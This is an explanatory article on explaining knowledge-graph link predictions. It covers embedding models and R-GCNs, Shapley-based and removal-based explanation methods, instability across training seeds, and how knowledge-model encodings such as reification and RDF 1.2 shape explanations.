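# Explaining the predictions of graph learning on knowledge graphs, and how the choice of knowledge model affects the explanations

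## What is a knowledge graph, and how does a model learn from one?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts in the form of labelled links between things. Search engines, online shops and question-answering systems use these graphs, and medical researchers use them to connect drugs, genes and diseases across many databases. Large knowledge graphs have gaps. In 2015, for example, 58% of scientists in DBpedia, a graph of facts from Wikipedia, had no link to their field of expertise (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, *Link Prediction or Perdition*, 2026).

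Machine-learning models can fill such gaps by learning patterns from the facts already in the graph. The most common models represent each thing and each kind of link as a list of numbers and compute predictions from these lists. People cannot tell from the numbers why a model predicted one fact rather than another, so researchers have developed various methods to explain these predictions.

### Triples, types and ontologies

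A knowledge graph consists of facts called triples, each in the form (head, relation, tail), such as (aspirin, treats, headache). The head and tail are entities, the things the graph describes, and the relation is the label on the link between them. In a drawing of the graph, entities are nodes and each triple is an arrow. The direction of the arrow often matters. In an example from the review *Constructing knowledge graphs and their biomedical applications*, a compound treats a disease and not the reverse, whereas resemblance between two compounds holds both ways.

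Consider a graph of four facts about two drugs, D and E, a gene G and a disease S:

- (D, targets, G)
- (E, targets, G)
- (E, treats, S)
- (G, associated with, S)

The graph lacks the triple (D, treats, S), but a model that has learned from the four facts predicts it. Two paths connect D to S. In the first, D targets G, and G is associated with S. In the second, D shares its target G with E, and E treats S.

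Both patterns occur in real data. Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, built Hetionet from 29 public resources. The graph has 47,031 entities of 11 types and about 2.25 million links of 24 types. They examined 1,206 kinds of path from a drug to a disease and measured how well each kind separates 755 known treatments from other drug–disease pairs. The baseline was the same measurement on shuffled graphs in which every node keeps its number of links. The path compound–binds–gene–associates–disease, the counterpart of D–G–S, scored 14.5 points above the baseline in area under the ROC curve, a 100-point scale on which guessing scores 50. The path compound–binds–gene–binds–compound–treats–disease, the counterpart of D–G–E–S, scored 21.7 points above it. The longer path, through a drug that already treats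 the disease, was therefore the better predictor, although the shorter path looks more like a biological mechanism.

Most knowledge graphs also assign each entity a type, or class, such as drug, gene or disease, using triples such as (D, type, drug). An ontology formally defines which types and relations exist and what rules they must follow. In the example, an ontology could require every *treats* link to lead from a drug to a disease, which would rule out (G, treats, S). The types, relations and rules, together with the data format, make up the graph's knowledge model.

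Rules can also yield new facts. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Explainable AI* (Bianchi, Rossiello and colleagues, 2020) uses the rule that a country's capital lies in that country, so a program can derive (Washington D.C., country, United States) from (Washington D.C., capital, United States). But many graphs contain many facts and few such rules. No rule can derive a treatment with certainty from a shared target, so people use learned models to predict triples like (D, treats, S).

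### Link prediction and its measures

In link prediction, the model ranks candidate answers to an incomplete triple such as (D, treats, ?) by scoring every entity as a possible tail. In node classification, it predicts an entity's category, for example whether S is a hereditary disease. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates both tasks with the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov. From his link to the Vaganova Academy, a model can infer the label *person*, which is classification, and the triple (Baryshnikov, lived in, Russia), which is link prediction.

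To test a link predictor, researchers hide some known triples, train the model on the rest, and check how highly it ranks each hidden answer. They test both directions, (E, treats, ?) and (?, treats, S). Ranking suits the task because most graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may be true or false. Researchers therefore have no facts known to be false, and Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues explain in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) that this biases ordinary measures such as accuracy.

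Suppose a model ranks the right answers to three questions 1st, 2nd and 10th. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by each rank, which here is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Hits@k is the share of right answers ranked in the top k, so Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1. If the third answer falls from rank 10 to rank 100, the MRR falls only to 0.50 and Hits@3 stays the same, but Hits@10 drops to 2/3 and the mean rank rises from 4.3 to 34.3.

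Suppose E treats S and also another disease, U, and the hidden triple is (E, treats, U). A model that ranks S first and U second has made no mistake, but U gets rank 2. The standard correction is to remove all other known true answers from the list before reading off the rank, which moves U to rank 1. In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues used this filtering on FB15k, a benchmark of general facts from the Freebase graph, and it cut the mean rank of their model from 243 to 125.

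High scores can still mislead. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that Toutanova and Chen found reversed copies of training triples in the test set of FB15k, so a model could do well by memorising. FB15k-237 is the version with these removed. Scores from graphs of different sizes also can't be compared directly, because the right answer is easier to find among fewer entities. In a test by Hoyt and colleagues, one model had a higher MRR on a graph of 14 entities than on one of about 40,000, but the order reversed once they corrected for chance.

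### How an embedding model computes a score

An embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and each relation, and scores a triple from its three vectors. TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats a relation as a shift. If a triple is true, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the tail's vector. The score is the distance between that sum and the tail's vector, and smaller is better.

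Let D = (0, 1) and treats = (2, 0). Their sum is (2, 1). If S is at (2, 1), its distance from the sum is 0. Another disease T at (2, 4) is at distance 3, so the model ranks S above T as an answer to (D, treats, ?).

Training produces these positions. It starts from random vectors. At each step the program takes a true triple, say (E, treats, S), and makes a corrupted copy by swapping the head or the tail for a random entity, say (E, treats, T). It then computes a loss:

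loss = max(0, margin + distance of the true triple − distance of the corrupted triple)

With a margin of 1 and distances of 0 and 3, the sum is −2, so the loss is 0 and the vectors don't change. If T were at (2, 1.5), the corrupted triple would have a distance of 0.5 and the loss would be 0.5. The program would then shift the vectors slightly to reduce the true triple's distance and increase the corrupted one's. It also rescales every entity vector to length 1 in each round, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by making the vectors longer. The coordinates here ignore that constraint to keep the numbers round. Some of the corrupted triples produced by random swaps may be true, as d'Amato (2025) points out in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*. For example, the program could pick (D, treats, S) itself as a false example.

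The four facts show how D ends up in the right place. If G is at (1, 3) and *targets* is (1, 2), the triples (D, targets, G) and (E, targets, G) fit exactly only if D and E are both at (0, 1). With *treats* at (2, 0), the triple (E, treats, S) fits exactly if S is at (0, 1) + (2, 0) = (2, 1). Since D has the same vector as E, D plus *treats* also gives S, although no triple connects D to S.

The triple (G, *associated with*, S) fits if *associated with* = (1, −2). It doesn't affect the prediction in this tiny graph, because no other triple uses the relation and training can set its vector to whatever leads from G to S. In a larger graph, thousands of gene–disease links share that vector, and the chain through the gene can also affect the prediction. The vectors of *targets* and *associated with* add up to (2, 0), the vector of *treats*. The trained vectors therefore fit both chains equally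 well, and the distance of 0 alone doesn't show that the prediction came from the chain through E.

Real models are far larger. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) put the usual vector length at 100 to 10,000 numbers and the size of industrial graphs at 100,000 to a billion entities. Bianchi and colleagues observe that a single position in such a vector rarely has a meaning anyone can name.

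Training also depends on chance, through the starting vectors, the order of the triples and the random swaps. Méroué and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. RotatE, which treats a relation as a rotation instead of a shift, had an MRR of 0.288 on FB15k-237, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across runs. But two RotatE runs shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers to a question, while two TransE runs shared nearly eight. An explanation of a prediction therefore applies to one trained copy of a model, and another copy with the same MRR may not make that prediction.

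### One layer of a relational graph neural network

TransE learns each entity's vector directly. A graph neural network computes a node's vector by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours. The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) of Schlichtkrull and colleagues has a separate matrix for each relation, so a neighbour's contribution depends on the kind of link. One layer computes, for every node i:

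new hᵢ = σ( Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣ hⱼ + W₀ hᵢ )

Here hᵢ is the node's current vector, and the sums run over all relations r and all neighbours j that r joins to i. Wᵣ is the learned matrix for r, and cᵢᵣ is usually the number of those neighbours, so the formula takes an average. W₀ hᵢ carries over the node's own vector, and σ is a function that typically replaces negative numbers with 0. Every relation has a reverse version with its own matrix, so information also flows against the arrows.

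Take the TransE coordinates as starting vectors, and suppose that every relation matrix halves its input while W₀ leaves it unchanged.

- D has one neighbour, G at (1, 3), which contributes (0.5, 1.5). With D's own (0, 1), the new vector is (0.5, 2.5).
- G receives (0, 0.5) as the average from D and E, and (1, 0.5) from S. With its own (1, 3), the new vector is (2, 4).
- S receives (0.5, 1.5) from G and (0, 0.5) from E. With its own (2, 1), the new vector is (2.5, 3).

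After this layer, D's vector reflects only D and G. A second layer repeats the calculation with the new vectors. D again takes half of G's vector, which now includes contributions from E and S. The result for D is (1, 2) + (0.5, 2.5) = (1.5, 4.5), of which (0.5, 0.25) comes from S. Each further layer extends the reach by one link, so after L layers a node's vector depends only on what lies within L links, or hops. The fact that E treats S is three links from D, so it enters D's vector only with a third layer, although it affects S's vector from the first layer.

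To score a triple, Schlichtkrull and colleagues pass the final vectors to DistMult, an embedding model that multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors position by position and sums the products. With one layer and the vector (1, 0.1) for *treats*, the score of (D, treats, S) is 0.5 × 1 × 2.5 + 2.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 2. A logistic function turns the score into 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. For node classification, the last layer instead outputs one number per category.

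Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported that their network, R-GCN, improved on DistMult alone by 29.8% on FB15k-237, but that advantage has not lasted. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) found that the link predictor was uncompetitive and took days to train, while rivals took under an hour, but confirmed that the network classifies nodes well. In the 2026 runs by Méroué and colleagues, R-GCN nearly matched DistMult on a graph of word meanings (MRR 0.415 against 0.422) and trailed it on a set of Wikidata facts (0.350 against 0.413).

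### Local and global, post-hoc and built-in, faithful and plausible

A local explanation gives the reason for one prediction, for example, that the model ranks S first for D because D targets G and G is associated with S. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its predictions. The drug model of Himmelstein and colleagues is a weighted sum of path measures, and its weights are a global explanation. The path through a shared gene to a disease has a weight of 0.20, and the path through a second drug has a weight of 0.22.

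Anyone can read those weights off the model, so its explanation is built in. TransE has no such weights, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method works out after training. d'Amato gives the example of a model predicting that Nick Mason's record label is Capitol Records. A post-hoc method returns two triples, which state that Mason's band is Pink Floyd and that Pink Floyd's label is Capitol Records. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, warn that such a method is separate from the model, so its explanation is not guaranteed to match what the model did.

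An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if a person in the field finds it convincing. Suppose a model ranks S highly for almost every drug because S has more *treats* links than any other disease in the graph. A biologist would still accept the chain from D through G to S as a good reason for the prediction, so the chain is plausible, but it is not faithful because the model did not rely on it. A faithful explanation would be that S has many known treatments, though this would not convince a biologist to test D.

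In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. They hold that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since people who already understood the model would need no explanation. They also argue that built-in explanations should count as faithful only after a test, and that faithfulness should be graded by degree. There is still no agreed test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

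### Who needs the explanations

The Hetionet model scored 209,168 drug–disease pairs, far more than any laboratory can test. *molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) studied how experts at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim choose which predictions to test. The experts range from laboratory biologists who know nothing about the computation to computational biologists who understand it in outline. They scan a ranked list for results that clash with what they know, read the evidence behind a few candidates and check it against outside sources. Candidates that pass these checks go on to laboratory tests.

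Explanations appear to help with such decisions. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a graph neural network that ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases and shows paths through the graph as reasons. Twelve clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists judged 16 of its predictions, 12 of which were correct. With explanations, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they took longer to decide. The trial was small, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it is evidence that the paths were useful, which is separate from whether they were faithful.

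Pharmacologists and regulators ask for more from an explanation than a path through the graph. Bertl and Sinno (2026), in *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, cite principles that the European and American drug agencies issued in January 2026, which call for clear information about a model's behaviour, uncertainty and limits. Bertl and Sinno add that the part of a graph that influenced a prediction is not necessarily a biological mechanism. It may reverse cause and effect or involve the wrong tissue.

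Developers want explanations to help them find faults. Schramm and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the horse pictures. An explanation of the classifier's decisions revealed this flaw. A plausible but unfaithful explanation, one that pointed to the horse's legs and mane, would have hidden it.

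## Why are these predictions harder to explain than those of a tabular model?

A bank's loan model might learn from a table with one row per applicant and columns for income, savings and payment history. People usually explain the predictions of a tabular model like this by feature attribution, which gives each column a share of the credit for the result. SHAP, a widely used method, bases the shares on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A link predictor has no columns to divide the credit among, and the obvious substitutes have their own problems.

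### Shapley values on a table

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, illustrate the method with a loan applicant who has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. Suppose the model gives this applicant a 0.60 chance of repaying, while its average prediction for other applicants is 0.50. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.10 among the three columns. The value of column i is

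φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of columns, and the sum runs over every set S of columns that leaves out i. The number of columns in S is |S|. To compute v(S), SHAP keeps the applicant's own values for the columns in S, fills in the other columns from the rows of other applicants, and averages the model's predictions. Suppose this gives the following results:

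| Columns with the applicant's own values | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| history | 0.80 |
| savings | 0.40 |
| loan size | 0.30 |
| history and savings | 0.70 |
| history and loan size | 0.70 |
| savings and loan size | 0.20 |
| all three | 0.60 |

With three columns, the weight in square brackets is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one column and 1/3 when it has two. The value of payment history is therefore

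1/3 × (0.80 − 0.50) + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.40) + 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.30) + 1/3 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.35

The same calculation gives −0.10 for savings and −0.15 for loan size, and the three values add up to 0.10. For a table with d columns, an exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) sets for each column, which is 4 here but over 500 million with 30 columns. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

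The method requires that every applicant has the same columns, that people understand what the columns mean, and that a program can change a value and run the trained model again. In the graph of drugs D and E, gene G and disease S, each of these conditions fails at least partly for the prediction (D, treats, S).

### No fixed list of candidates

A graph has no columns, so an explanation has to consist of triples, and the number of triples varies by entity. D appears in one triple and E in two. FB15k-237 has 310,116 triples and 14,541 entities, so an entity appears in about 43 triples on average, and some entities in such graphs appear in thousands.

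The triples that matter don't have to mention the drug. (E, treats, S) doesn't mention D, but it helped move S's vector close to the sum of the vectors for D and *treats*. A method that searches only D's own triples can return nothing but (D, targets, G). *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model predicts that Paris is in Europe. The graph supports this with a chain of three triples, from Paris to Île-de-France to France to Europe. A method restricted to triples about Paris finds only the first.

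Lonardi and colleagues therefore define the candidates as all training triples. They suggest keeping only the triples connected to the head by some chain of links, but in a well-connected graph that is still nearly all of them. With a graph neural network, the search only needs to cover the triples its layers can reach. With one layer, the score of (D, treats, S) depends on the three triples that touch D or S, and a second layer adds (E, targets, G).

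The possible explanations also depend on how the facts are written in the graph. *Veni, Vidi, Vici* (Sardina, Costabello and Guéret, 2024) gives the example of a graph that can either state directly that Gandalf is an enemy of Sauron or leave this to be inferred from other links. A person learns the same thing from both versions, but an explanation can cite the direct triple only if the graph contains it.

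### Positions in a vector have no meaning

SHAP could treat each number in the vectors as a column. In the TransE example, D is (0, 1), *treats* is (2, 0) and S is (2, 1), which makes six columns. The first number of *treats* might contribute most to the prediction, but that would not help a pharmacologist. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, point out that attribution works for images and sentences because people can read the inputs, whereas the input of an embedding model is three vectors.

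The positions are also arbitrary. If we swap the two numbers in every vector, D becomes (1, 0), *treats* becomes (0, 2) and S becomes (1, 2). Every distance and prediction stays the same, but all the credit SHAP gave to the first position moves to the second.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest instead looking at which entities have similar vectors. Someone who had never heard of New York City could guess its topic from nearby vectors, such as those of Washington D.C. and the United States. This gives an idea of what the model has learned about an entity but doesn't identify the facts behind a particular prediction. To find those facts, a method has to go back to the triples that shaped the vectors.

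### The evidence is in the training data

TransE computes the score of (D, treats, S) from three vectors and uses no other triple. If someone deletes (D, targets, G) from the graph after training, the distance is still 0. To find out whether that triple mattered, one has to retrain the model without it and check where S now ranks. Lonardi and colleagues define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the rank of the predicted answer the most. If one training run takes an hour, testing 1,000 candidate sets for a single prediction takes about 42 days.

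A graph neural network is closer to the tabular case because it takes the graph as input when it makes a prediction. In the one-layer R-GCN example, deleting (D, targets, G) leaves D with only its own vector, (0, 1). Without retraining, the score of (D, treats, S) falls from 2 to 0.3, and the probability from 0.88 to 0.57. However, the network learned its matrices and starting vectors from a graph that included the deleted triple, and a graph with missing links may be unlike anything it was trained on.

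Rossi and colleagues note that fully retraining the model for every candidate is infeasible. Their method, Kelpie, retrains only one entity's vector. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) presents a method for embedding models that needs no retraining. These shortcuts make explanations practical to compute, but a triple that looks important under a shortcut may matter little after full retraining.

### Many combinations of overlapping facts

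Suppose 50 triples are close enough to D and S to consider. They form 50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760 sets of five, and testing them all would take about 242 years at one hour per training run. Kelpie keeps the 20 most promising triples of an entity and considers sets of up to four, which leaves 6,195 sets. It tests the most likely sets first and typically stops after a few dozen or a few hundred tests. When Rossi and colleagues replaced this search with SHAP's procedure, explaining the same predictions took hundreds of thousands of partial retrainings.

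Testing the 50 triples one at a time would take much less computation, but it fails when facts overlap. In one of Rossi and colleagues' tests, a model predicted that the town of Penarth is in Wales. Two methods that return a single triple both chose the one placing Penarth in South Wales. When the researchers removed that triple and fully retrained the model, it still made the prediction, because other triples placed the town in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan. The prediction disappeared only after they removed all three triples.

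Suppose three such triples overlap, so that any one of them is enough for a prediction. Removing only one has no effect, so each seems irrelevant. Shapley values instead give each triple a third of the credit. If the graph had contained only one of them, that triple would have received all the credit, even though the town's location and the prediction would be the same.

Overlap also means that a prediction can have several good explanations, such as the two chains that link D to S. *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* provides a dataset about French royalty in which a prediction can have several correct explanations, each scored by people. Kelpie returns only the first set that passes its test, even if others of the same size would also pass.

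Explanations of different sizes are also hard to compare. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, removing one triple drops a correct answer from first place to 16th, and removing two others drops it to 31st. The first explanation is shorter and the second has more effect, so neither is simply better.

They also ran Kelpie on 50 correct first-place predictions by ComplEx, an embedding model that uses complex numbers, on FB15k-237. Kelpie chose almost four triples per prediction on average, but 36 of the 50 predictions (72%) still ranked first after they removed these triples and retrained the model. In Rossi and colleagues' own test of Kelpie with ComplEx on this graph, 41 of 100 stayed first. Overlapping facts may explain why some predictions stayed first. Another reason, according to Rossi and colleagues, is that some answers in FB15k-237 are easy to guess whatever the graph states about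 the entity. The gap between 72% and 41% also shows how much such results can vary between experiments. According to Sardina and colleagues, the field has no agreed definition or measure of explainability, which makes progress hard to compare.

### Models that change from run to run

An explanation applies to only one trained copy of a model, so it matters how much the copies differ. In a study of random seeds, Méroué and colleagues compared five copies each of seven models, including TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx and R-GCN, on FB15k-237, the word graph WN18RR and CoDEx-S, a set of Wikidata facts.

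The MRR usually varied by 0.003 or less between runs, but the answers varied far more. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to about 60% of the questions or fewer, so adding the top answers to the graph would add about 40% different triples depending on the seed. For RotatE on FB15k-237, the five runs agreed on the full top ten for only 54 of 40,932 questions, and for nearly a quarter of the questions no entity was in all five lists. TransE was the most stable, with the same top answer for at least 80% of questions. The vectors also changed between runs. Two DistMult runs on FB15k-237 shared on average only 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours, which weakens the case for interpreting a vector through the entities near it.

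Méroué and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Each source alone caused about as much disagreement as all of them together. Training with identical seeds on five different types of graphics card had a similar effect. A higher MRR did not guarantee more stable answers. Combining five runs by voting reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it.

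In *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained 12 link predictors on the same three graphs with 20 seeds each. Ten were neural models, and the other two, AMIE and AnyBURL, search the graph for rules. For each question, they took the best rank that any of a model's 20 runs gave the right answer, and computed the MRR from these ranks. Combining the runs this way raised the MRR of ConvE, a neural embedding model, on CoDEx-S from 0.45 for an average run to 0.64. AnyBURL's MRR rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 on CoDEx-S, but from 0.25 to 0.34 on FB15k-237. These combined scores are upper limits, because picking the best run for each question requires knowing the answer, and they would be higher than the average even if the runs differed only by luck.

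The study also found that for about a third of the questions, no run of any model ranked the right answer first. On FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S, nearly a fifth of the questions were solvable by only one to three of the 12 models, even with 20 runs each. Runs of the same model tended to solve the same questions, except those of NBFNet, a graph neural network, which differed from each other about as much as runs of different embedding models.

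Neither study looked at explanations, but their results matter for explaining predictions. If a model ranks S first for D in one run and tenth in the next, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first run is a poor reason to test the drug. Researchers can check for this by retraining with other seeds before explaining anything. Removal tests need a similar control. If S drops from first place after someone removes (D, targets, G) and retrains, chance alone may be the cause, and only retraining on the complete graph with other seeds can show how likely that is.

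The 60% figure may overstate the risk for correct predictions. Lonardi and colleagues tested another method on the same 50 ComplEx predictions, and 48 still ranked first after removal and retraining. Retraining by itself therefore seems to have changed few of these answers, although the test covered only one model on one graph.

### How much of this is also true of tables?

Tables have some of the same problems. When SHAP fills in missing columns from other rows, it can create implausible applicants, such as one with a very large loan and almost no income. Hwang and colleagues stress that different choices of rows define different Shapley values, so there is more than one correct answer. When columns overlap, as age and date of birth do, credit splits between them as it does between the triples about Penarth. According to Rossi and colleagues, most Shapley methods assume that features are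 independent, and the one version they know of that drops this assumption takes much longer to run.

SHAP results aren't stable either. Hwang and colleagues explained the same model's refusal of one loan application twice. The main reasons were the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. With a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important column differed between runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same in 96–97% of runs. Retraining also changes the explanations of tabular models, and on the smaller datasets it generally changed them more than rerunning SHAP did. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports, without reference to graphs, that models with similar accuracy may rely on different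 features because of randomness in training. Two link predictors that both rank S first may likewise do so for different reasons.

Only graphs lack a fixed list of candidate explanations. Meaningless inputs and evidence that can be found only by retraining are specific to embedding models, and graph neural networks avoid part of the problem. A bank would also have to retrain its tabular model to find out which past borrowers shaped it, but it can answer most questions about an applicant by changing the applicant's own values.

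The number of combinations, the overlap and the instability affect both tabular and graph models, but they are worse in graphs. A table with 50 columns also has 2,118,760 sets of five, but testing one only requires running the trained model again, whereas testing a set of facts in an embedding model requires relearning at least one vector. In a table, accuracy can limit instability. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no loan decisions right can disagree on at most 20% of applicants. This limit doesn't apply to link prediction. In Rossi and colleagues' experiments, ComplEx put the right answer first for 27% of the test questions on FB15k-237, and for the other 73% two runs can give different answers from more than 14,000 entities.

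## What is a knowledge model, and how does it limit what an explanation can show?

A knowledge model determines a graph's data format, types, relations and rules. It also determines whether the graph uses intermediate nodes (nodes that stand for a fact or an event) and whether it includes facts that follow from other facts. An explanation can include only what the graph contains, so it can't include a dose if the graph doesn't record doses. It is also harder to read if the knowledge model splits one fact into several triples.

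### Facts about more than two things

A triple joins two things, but many facts involve more. The main standard for triples is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. According to W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), RDF can express a relation among more than two things only indirectly.

Some larger facts can be split into triples without losing information. A person's birth date and birthplace can go into separate triples because each person has only one of each. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that loses information when split. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911. Separate triples would link her to the prize, both years and both fields, but wouldn't show which year goes with which field.

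Medical facts are often like Curie's prizes. Suppose trial T tests the predicted treatment from the running example and finds that drug D treats disease S at 5 mg. If a second trial finds the same at 10 mg, the graph has to record which dose each trial used.

### One fact in several encodings

The simplest encoding is a plain triple:

```
D --treats--> S
```

D and S are one hop apart. The triple has no place for the dose or the trial.

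Standard reification, RDF's own older method, adds a node N that stands for the statement "D treats S" and attaches everything else to N. RDF calls the head, relation and tail of a triple its subject, predicate and object.

```
D <--subject-- N --object--> S
               N --type--> Statement
               N --predicate--> treats
               N --dose--> 5 mg
               N --source--> trial T
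```

This takes six triples, and the path from D to S now has two hops. The relation *treats* has become a node. The six triples describe the statement (D, treats, S) but don't include it. Adding it would make seven triples and restore the direct link.

An n-ary node stands for the treatment rather than for a statement about it:

```
D <--drug-- N --disease--> S
            N --dose--> 5 mg
            N --source--> trial T
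```

The encoding has four triples, or five if N also gets a type such as *treatment*. D is again two hops from S. According to Weikum and colleagues, two large general graphs, Freebase and Wikidata, use nodes like N.

A singleton property is a relation created for a single triple. Egami, Matsushita and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparison of Metadata Representation Models for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that singleton properties were meant to avoid the extra triples and long database queries of standard reification.

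```
D --treats#1--> S
treats#1 --singleton property of--> treats
treats#1 --dose--> 5 mg
treats#1 --source--> trial T
```

D and S are still one hop apart in the four triples, but the relation between them is now *treats#1*, which links no other pair of nodes.

RDF-star, which Olaf Hartig and Bryan Thompson proposed in 2014, lets a whole triple take the place of a node:

```
D --treats--> S
<<D treats S>> --dose--> 5 mg
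<<D treats S>> --source--> trial T
```

This makes three triples, the fact and two annotations, with one hop from D to S. Many databases already support RDF-star, but W3C's working group has changed the design for the next version of the standard, RDF 1.2. There, a triple inside another triple may appear only as the tail, so the annotations need a node of their own:

```
D --treats--> S
N --reifies--> <<( D treats S )>>
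N --dose--> 5 mg
N --source--> trial T
```

W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) has a similar example, Bob's interest in the Mona Lisa since 1998, which also takes four triples. The extra node is useful when the same fact holds more than once. *Foundation of triple terms and reification* (Champin, Franconi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton, who were married from 1964 to 1974 and again from 1975 to 1976. In RDF-star, all four years would attach to the same triple, so the graph would not show which start year goes with which end year. In RDF 1.2, each marriage has its own node. Two trials of D for S would cause the same problem in RDF-star, and RDF 1.2 would solve it by giving each trial its own node.

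RDF 1.2 can also describe a claim without asserting it. In an example from Champin and colleagues, the graph records that John believes the moon is made of cheese without stating that the belief is true. A medical graph could record a disputed trial result in the same way. An explanation method would then have to distinguish these claims from asserted facts, or it could justify a prediction with something the graph doesn't assert.

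RDF 1.2 is not yet a finished standard. W3C published it in April 2026 as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which software developers try out a specification. On 13 August 2026, the working group was still setting up a place to collect developers' reports, according to its meeting minutes (*RDF and SPARQL Working Group*, 2026). The group has until 30 April 2027 to finish its work (*RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter*, 2025).

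Two other formats attach details directly to a link. In a property graph, each link can carry named values, so the fact becomes one *treats* link with the values "dose: 5 mg" and "source: trial T". Two trials become two parallel links. The values are usually plain text or numbers, so trial T would not be a node with links to its sponsor or its other results. According to KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), from a conference on knowledge graphs, the new RDF features provide what advocates of property graphs had long said RDF lacked.

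A hyper-relational fact is a triple with a set of extra pairs, called qualifiers. *Query Embedding on Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs* (Alivanistos, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2021) defines it as (h, r, t, qp), where qp is a set of pairs, each with a relation and an entity, as in (Albert Einstein, educated at, ETH Zurich, {(degree, BSc)}). The fact about D becomes (D, treats, S, {(dose, 5 mg), (source, trial T)}). The trial is an entity here, so it can appear in other facts.

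| Encoding | Size | Hops from D to S | Dose and source | Keeps two trials apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain triple | 1 triple | 1 | no | no |
| Standard reification | 6 triples | 2 | yes | yes |
| N-ary node | 4 triples | 2 | yes | yes |
| Singleton property | 4 triples | 1 | yes | yes |
| RDF-star | 3 triples | 1 | yes | no |
| RDF 1.2 | 4 triples | 1 | yes | yes |
| Property graph | 1 link, 2 values | 1 | yes | yes |
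| Hyper-relational fact | 1 triple, 2 qualifiers | 1 | yes | yes |

### How the benchmark graphs lost their intermediate nodes

*On the Representation and Embedding of Knowledge Bases Beyond Binary Relations* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than a third of the entities in Freebase take part in facts about more than two things. Freebase, the source of the benchmarks FB15k and FB15k-237, stores these facts with intermediate nodes, but the benchmarks do not contain those nodes.

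Wen and colleagues worked out how the conversion removed intermediate nodes. It linked every pair of a node's neighbours directly, labelled each new link by joining the two role names, and deleted the node. For example, the fact that Benedict Cumberbatch played Alan Turing in *The Imitation Game* becomes three links: actor to character, actor to film and character to film. A fact with four participants becomes six links.

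The conversion shortens the paths but cannot be reversed. Suppose a graph records three treatments:

- D treats S at 10 mg
- D treats U at 5 mg
- E treats S at 5 mg

After the conversion, D has links to S and to 5 mg, and S has a link to 5 mg. The graph never recorded a treatment of S with D at 5 mg, but such a treatment would have produced the same three links. An explanation that combined them would describe a treatment that nobody had tested. Kelpie, the explanation method that retrains one entity's vector, could select only such pairwise links in its tests on FB15k-237, so those results don't show how it would handle intermediate nodes.

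### Types, inferred facts, inverses and values

Two graphs of the same facts in the same format can still differ, for example in how specific their types are. A medical graph might have a single type, *disorder*, for both diseases and symptoms. The explanation "D shares a target with E, and E treats S" is a reason to expect that D treats the disease if S is an infection, but only that it relieves a symptom if S is the fever the infection causes. The type *disorder* hides this difference from the reader and from any model that relies on types.

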